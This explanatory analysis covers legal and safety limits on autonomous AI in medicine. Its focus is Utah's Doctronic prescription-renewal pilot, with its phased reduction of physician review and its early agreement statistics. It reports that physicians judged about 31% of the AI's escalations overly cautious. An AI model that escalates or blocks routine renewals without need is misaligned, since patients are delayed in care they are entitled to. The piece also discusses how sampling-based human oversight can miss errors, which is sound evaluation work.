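A certified AI product can still be illegal to use without a human. UK rules on medical radiation require every imaging study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* interprets the rules as also requiring a human operator to sign the final report, so an AI cannot lawfully report a normal chest X-ray alone.

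This rule has a clinical reason, which is that a report has to explain what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An AI that receives only the image cannot take history and symptoms into account, so a hospital would have to pick out such patients first, as with women who report a lump at breast screening.

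The article identifies two further obstacles. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation gives people a right to opt out of decisions made solely by automated processing if the effects are significant, so hospitals would need a separate route for patients who want a human reader. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed tumour. Under the instructions for current products, the health professional is usually responsible, but that rule is hard to apply if no professional was involved.

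Changing the law would not be enough to make patients accept autonomous AI. In a survey the article cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah removed its legal obstacle by agreement with a company. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October despite the word "draft" in its title. A request goes through these steps:

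1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the label or pill bottle, and the AI reads the name, drug and dose. If it cannot do so, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support.
3. The system checks the pharmacy dispensing record. If this shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
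4. The AI asks about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. The agreement therefore handles conflicting records well, but an unreadable label leads to a block with no automatic referral to a clinician, even though a patient who has run out of tablets needs more than technical support.

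### Fixed blocks on drugs and requests

The pilot's firmest protection is its list of 192 drugs, the only ones the AI may renew. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The AI also may not start a new drug or change a dose. These exclusions are fixed blocks that need no estimate of probability.

A list of permitted drugs cannot rule out every contraindication. The list here includes both lisinopril and a drug containing sacubitril, which are dangerous together, and the agreement's list of questions does not mention pregnancy by name. The AI has to detect the drug combination or the pregnancy from the dispensing record or the patient's answers. A hard stop for each known contraindication would be safer.

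In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter limits after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and prohibit autonomous renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids. For long-term prednisone, a physician would have to see the patient at day 60 and every three months after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the file would have to include a blood test done within 30 days of the first refill.

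The proposal for chlorthalidone seems right, but the Office did not propose a blood test for furosemide, torsemide or hydrochlorothiazide, diuretics on the same list that can disturb the same blood salts. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the medical board, reports that one drug has since come off the list but does not name it.

### From review to pass in three phases

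The agreement loosens human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of renewals the AI approves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Human review |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Pass |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% each month, afterwards | Pass |

Some other accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two will sample 10% of cases, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by sampling of about 10%. The state's April 2026 account matches the agreement. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so a later change is possible. The difference matters because the agreement has a physician check all of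 the first 1,000 patients' renewals that weren't reviewed in advance, soon after they take effect, while a 10% sample would miss most mistakes in that phase.

The move from phase one to phase two matters most for patients, because from then on a wrong approval can reach the pharmacy before a physician sees it. The agreement lists measures for deciding whether to make this move, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold the AI must meet. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether the state expanded the pilot because the evidence was good enough or because everyone was ready to proceed.

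Phase one is also small. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the AI approves 72% of the requests, physicians will have checked about 180 approvals. Finding no unsafe approvals would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1.7%, just inside the 2% limit in the renewal example. A single unsafe approval would raise that upper bound to 2.6%.

In phase three, sampling would mostly detect common problems. Suppose the AI passed 1,000 renewals a month and 10 were unsafe. A 5% sample would miss all 10 in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. Drawing more of the sample from riskier drugs and patients with incomplete records would find problems sooner, as long as part of the sample remained random.

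### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare give the percentages, shown below as counts per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | First physician agreed | 66 |
| | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
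| | Neither found renewal appropriate | 2 |
| Escalated (28) | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The higher figure favors the AI because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Rechecking the 66 renewals that the first physician approved might have shown some of them to be doubtful.

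In the 9% of recommendations where the first physician disagreed, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, while the AI had found the information sufficient. These cases would have passed in phase two. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, gives the risk in the disputed cases as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

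Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The Office, however, described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

The Office has the better case on these figures. In the renewal example, a review is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that passing the case would be unsafe, and here physicians thought that more than two thirds of escalations were needed. Some recommended renewals also lacked information that a physician wanted. Tuning the AI only to reduce unnecessary escalations would probably increase the number of these renewals.

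### Denied or escalated?

Fierce Healthcare describes the 28% as denials, while TechTarget describes them as escalations to a physician. The agreement may have contributed to the confusion, because its workflow sends doubtful cases to a physician but its reporting rules have Doctronic count requests that the AI "accepted" and "denied".

If the AI had denied the 28 requests, 9 in 100 patients would have been refused a renewal for reasons a physician considered overly cautious, whereas if it escalated them, those patients had to wait for a physician, who could still renew the drug. TechTarget's account fits the workflow better. A useful report would separately count the patients turned away at the identity or label check, those sent to a physician, and those the physician refused. It would also state how long each group waited and whether anyone ran out of tablets.

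### Agreement is weak evidence of safety

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the pilot's success. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the original plan for having no independent evaluation, and the state has since started one.

A second problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, as independent reviewers would too. If the AI failed to ask about pregnancy, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the reviewer might see nothing wrong and agree. The agreement rate measures whether physicians draw the same conclusion from the AI's notes, so it can be high even when the notes leave out something important. To test the notes, a clinician would have to interview a sample of patients again and check their full medical records.

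According to the state's slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This counts in the AI's favour, since nobody should expect it to match every physician. But physicians may agree on easy cases and miss the same things in hard ones. The number of cases is also small. Even if physicians had checked 180 recommendations, a 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

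The most important gap is that the pilot has no comparison group. It has not measured how often ordinary renewals would fail the same review, or whether its patients take their drugs more regularly or have fewer side effects than similar patients elsewhere. The Office acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet and plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

A randomised trial could assign patients who request a renewal to Doctronic or to their usual clinic, then count missed doses, overdue blood tests and hospital visits. A cheaper first step would be to have independent physicians judge a mix of AI and ordinary renewals without knowing which were which.

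Evidence from before the launch does not fill the gap. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

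The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

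The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

The reply is convincing for phase one, where the AI's recommendation has no effect until a physician approves it, but not for phases two and three, when that safeguard ends. In a June letter to the board focused on this change, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety and opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. The board's argument has a weakness too, since ordinary refills often get no such reassessment. The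 AI might do better than a hurried doctor, but the pilot has not shown this.

The same difficulty affects the Office's plan for missing records. In its memorandum, the Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It rejected this because it would exclude patients who have no regular doctor (about 22% of Utah adults, by one estimate) or who decline the appointment. It preferred that Doctronic recommend both options and record the reason if a patient declines.

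This keeps the service open to people who may need it most, but recording a reason does not make up for a missing potassium result. The Office also justifies its choice by noting that physicians review every renewal in phase one, so it should reconsider before phase two.

Responsibility for harm was also in dispute. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice, and limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. If Doctronic had to pay for injuries, it would have less reason to set the pass threshold too low.

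An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the risk of harm to typical users.

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. This suggests the state has not rushed, although slow recruitment could also explain it.

### First prescriptions for acne

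*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that goes beyond renewals by having an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

An AI can make more kinds of mistakes with a first prescription than with a renewal. For a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne and which treatment is suitable. To limit the harm from a mistake, the pilot restricts the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

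Nolla's stages are less than half the size of Doctronic's. If physicians found no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for treatments where mistakes mostly irritate the skin or delay the right diagnosis, but it would be too high for a drug like lisinopril.
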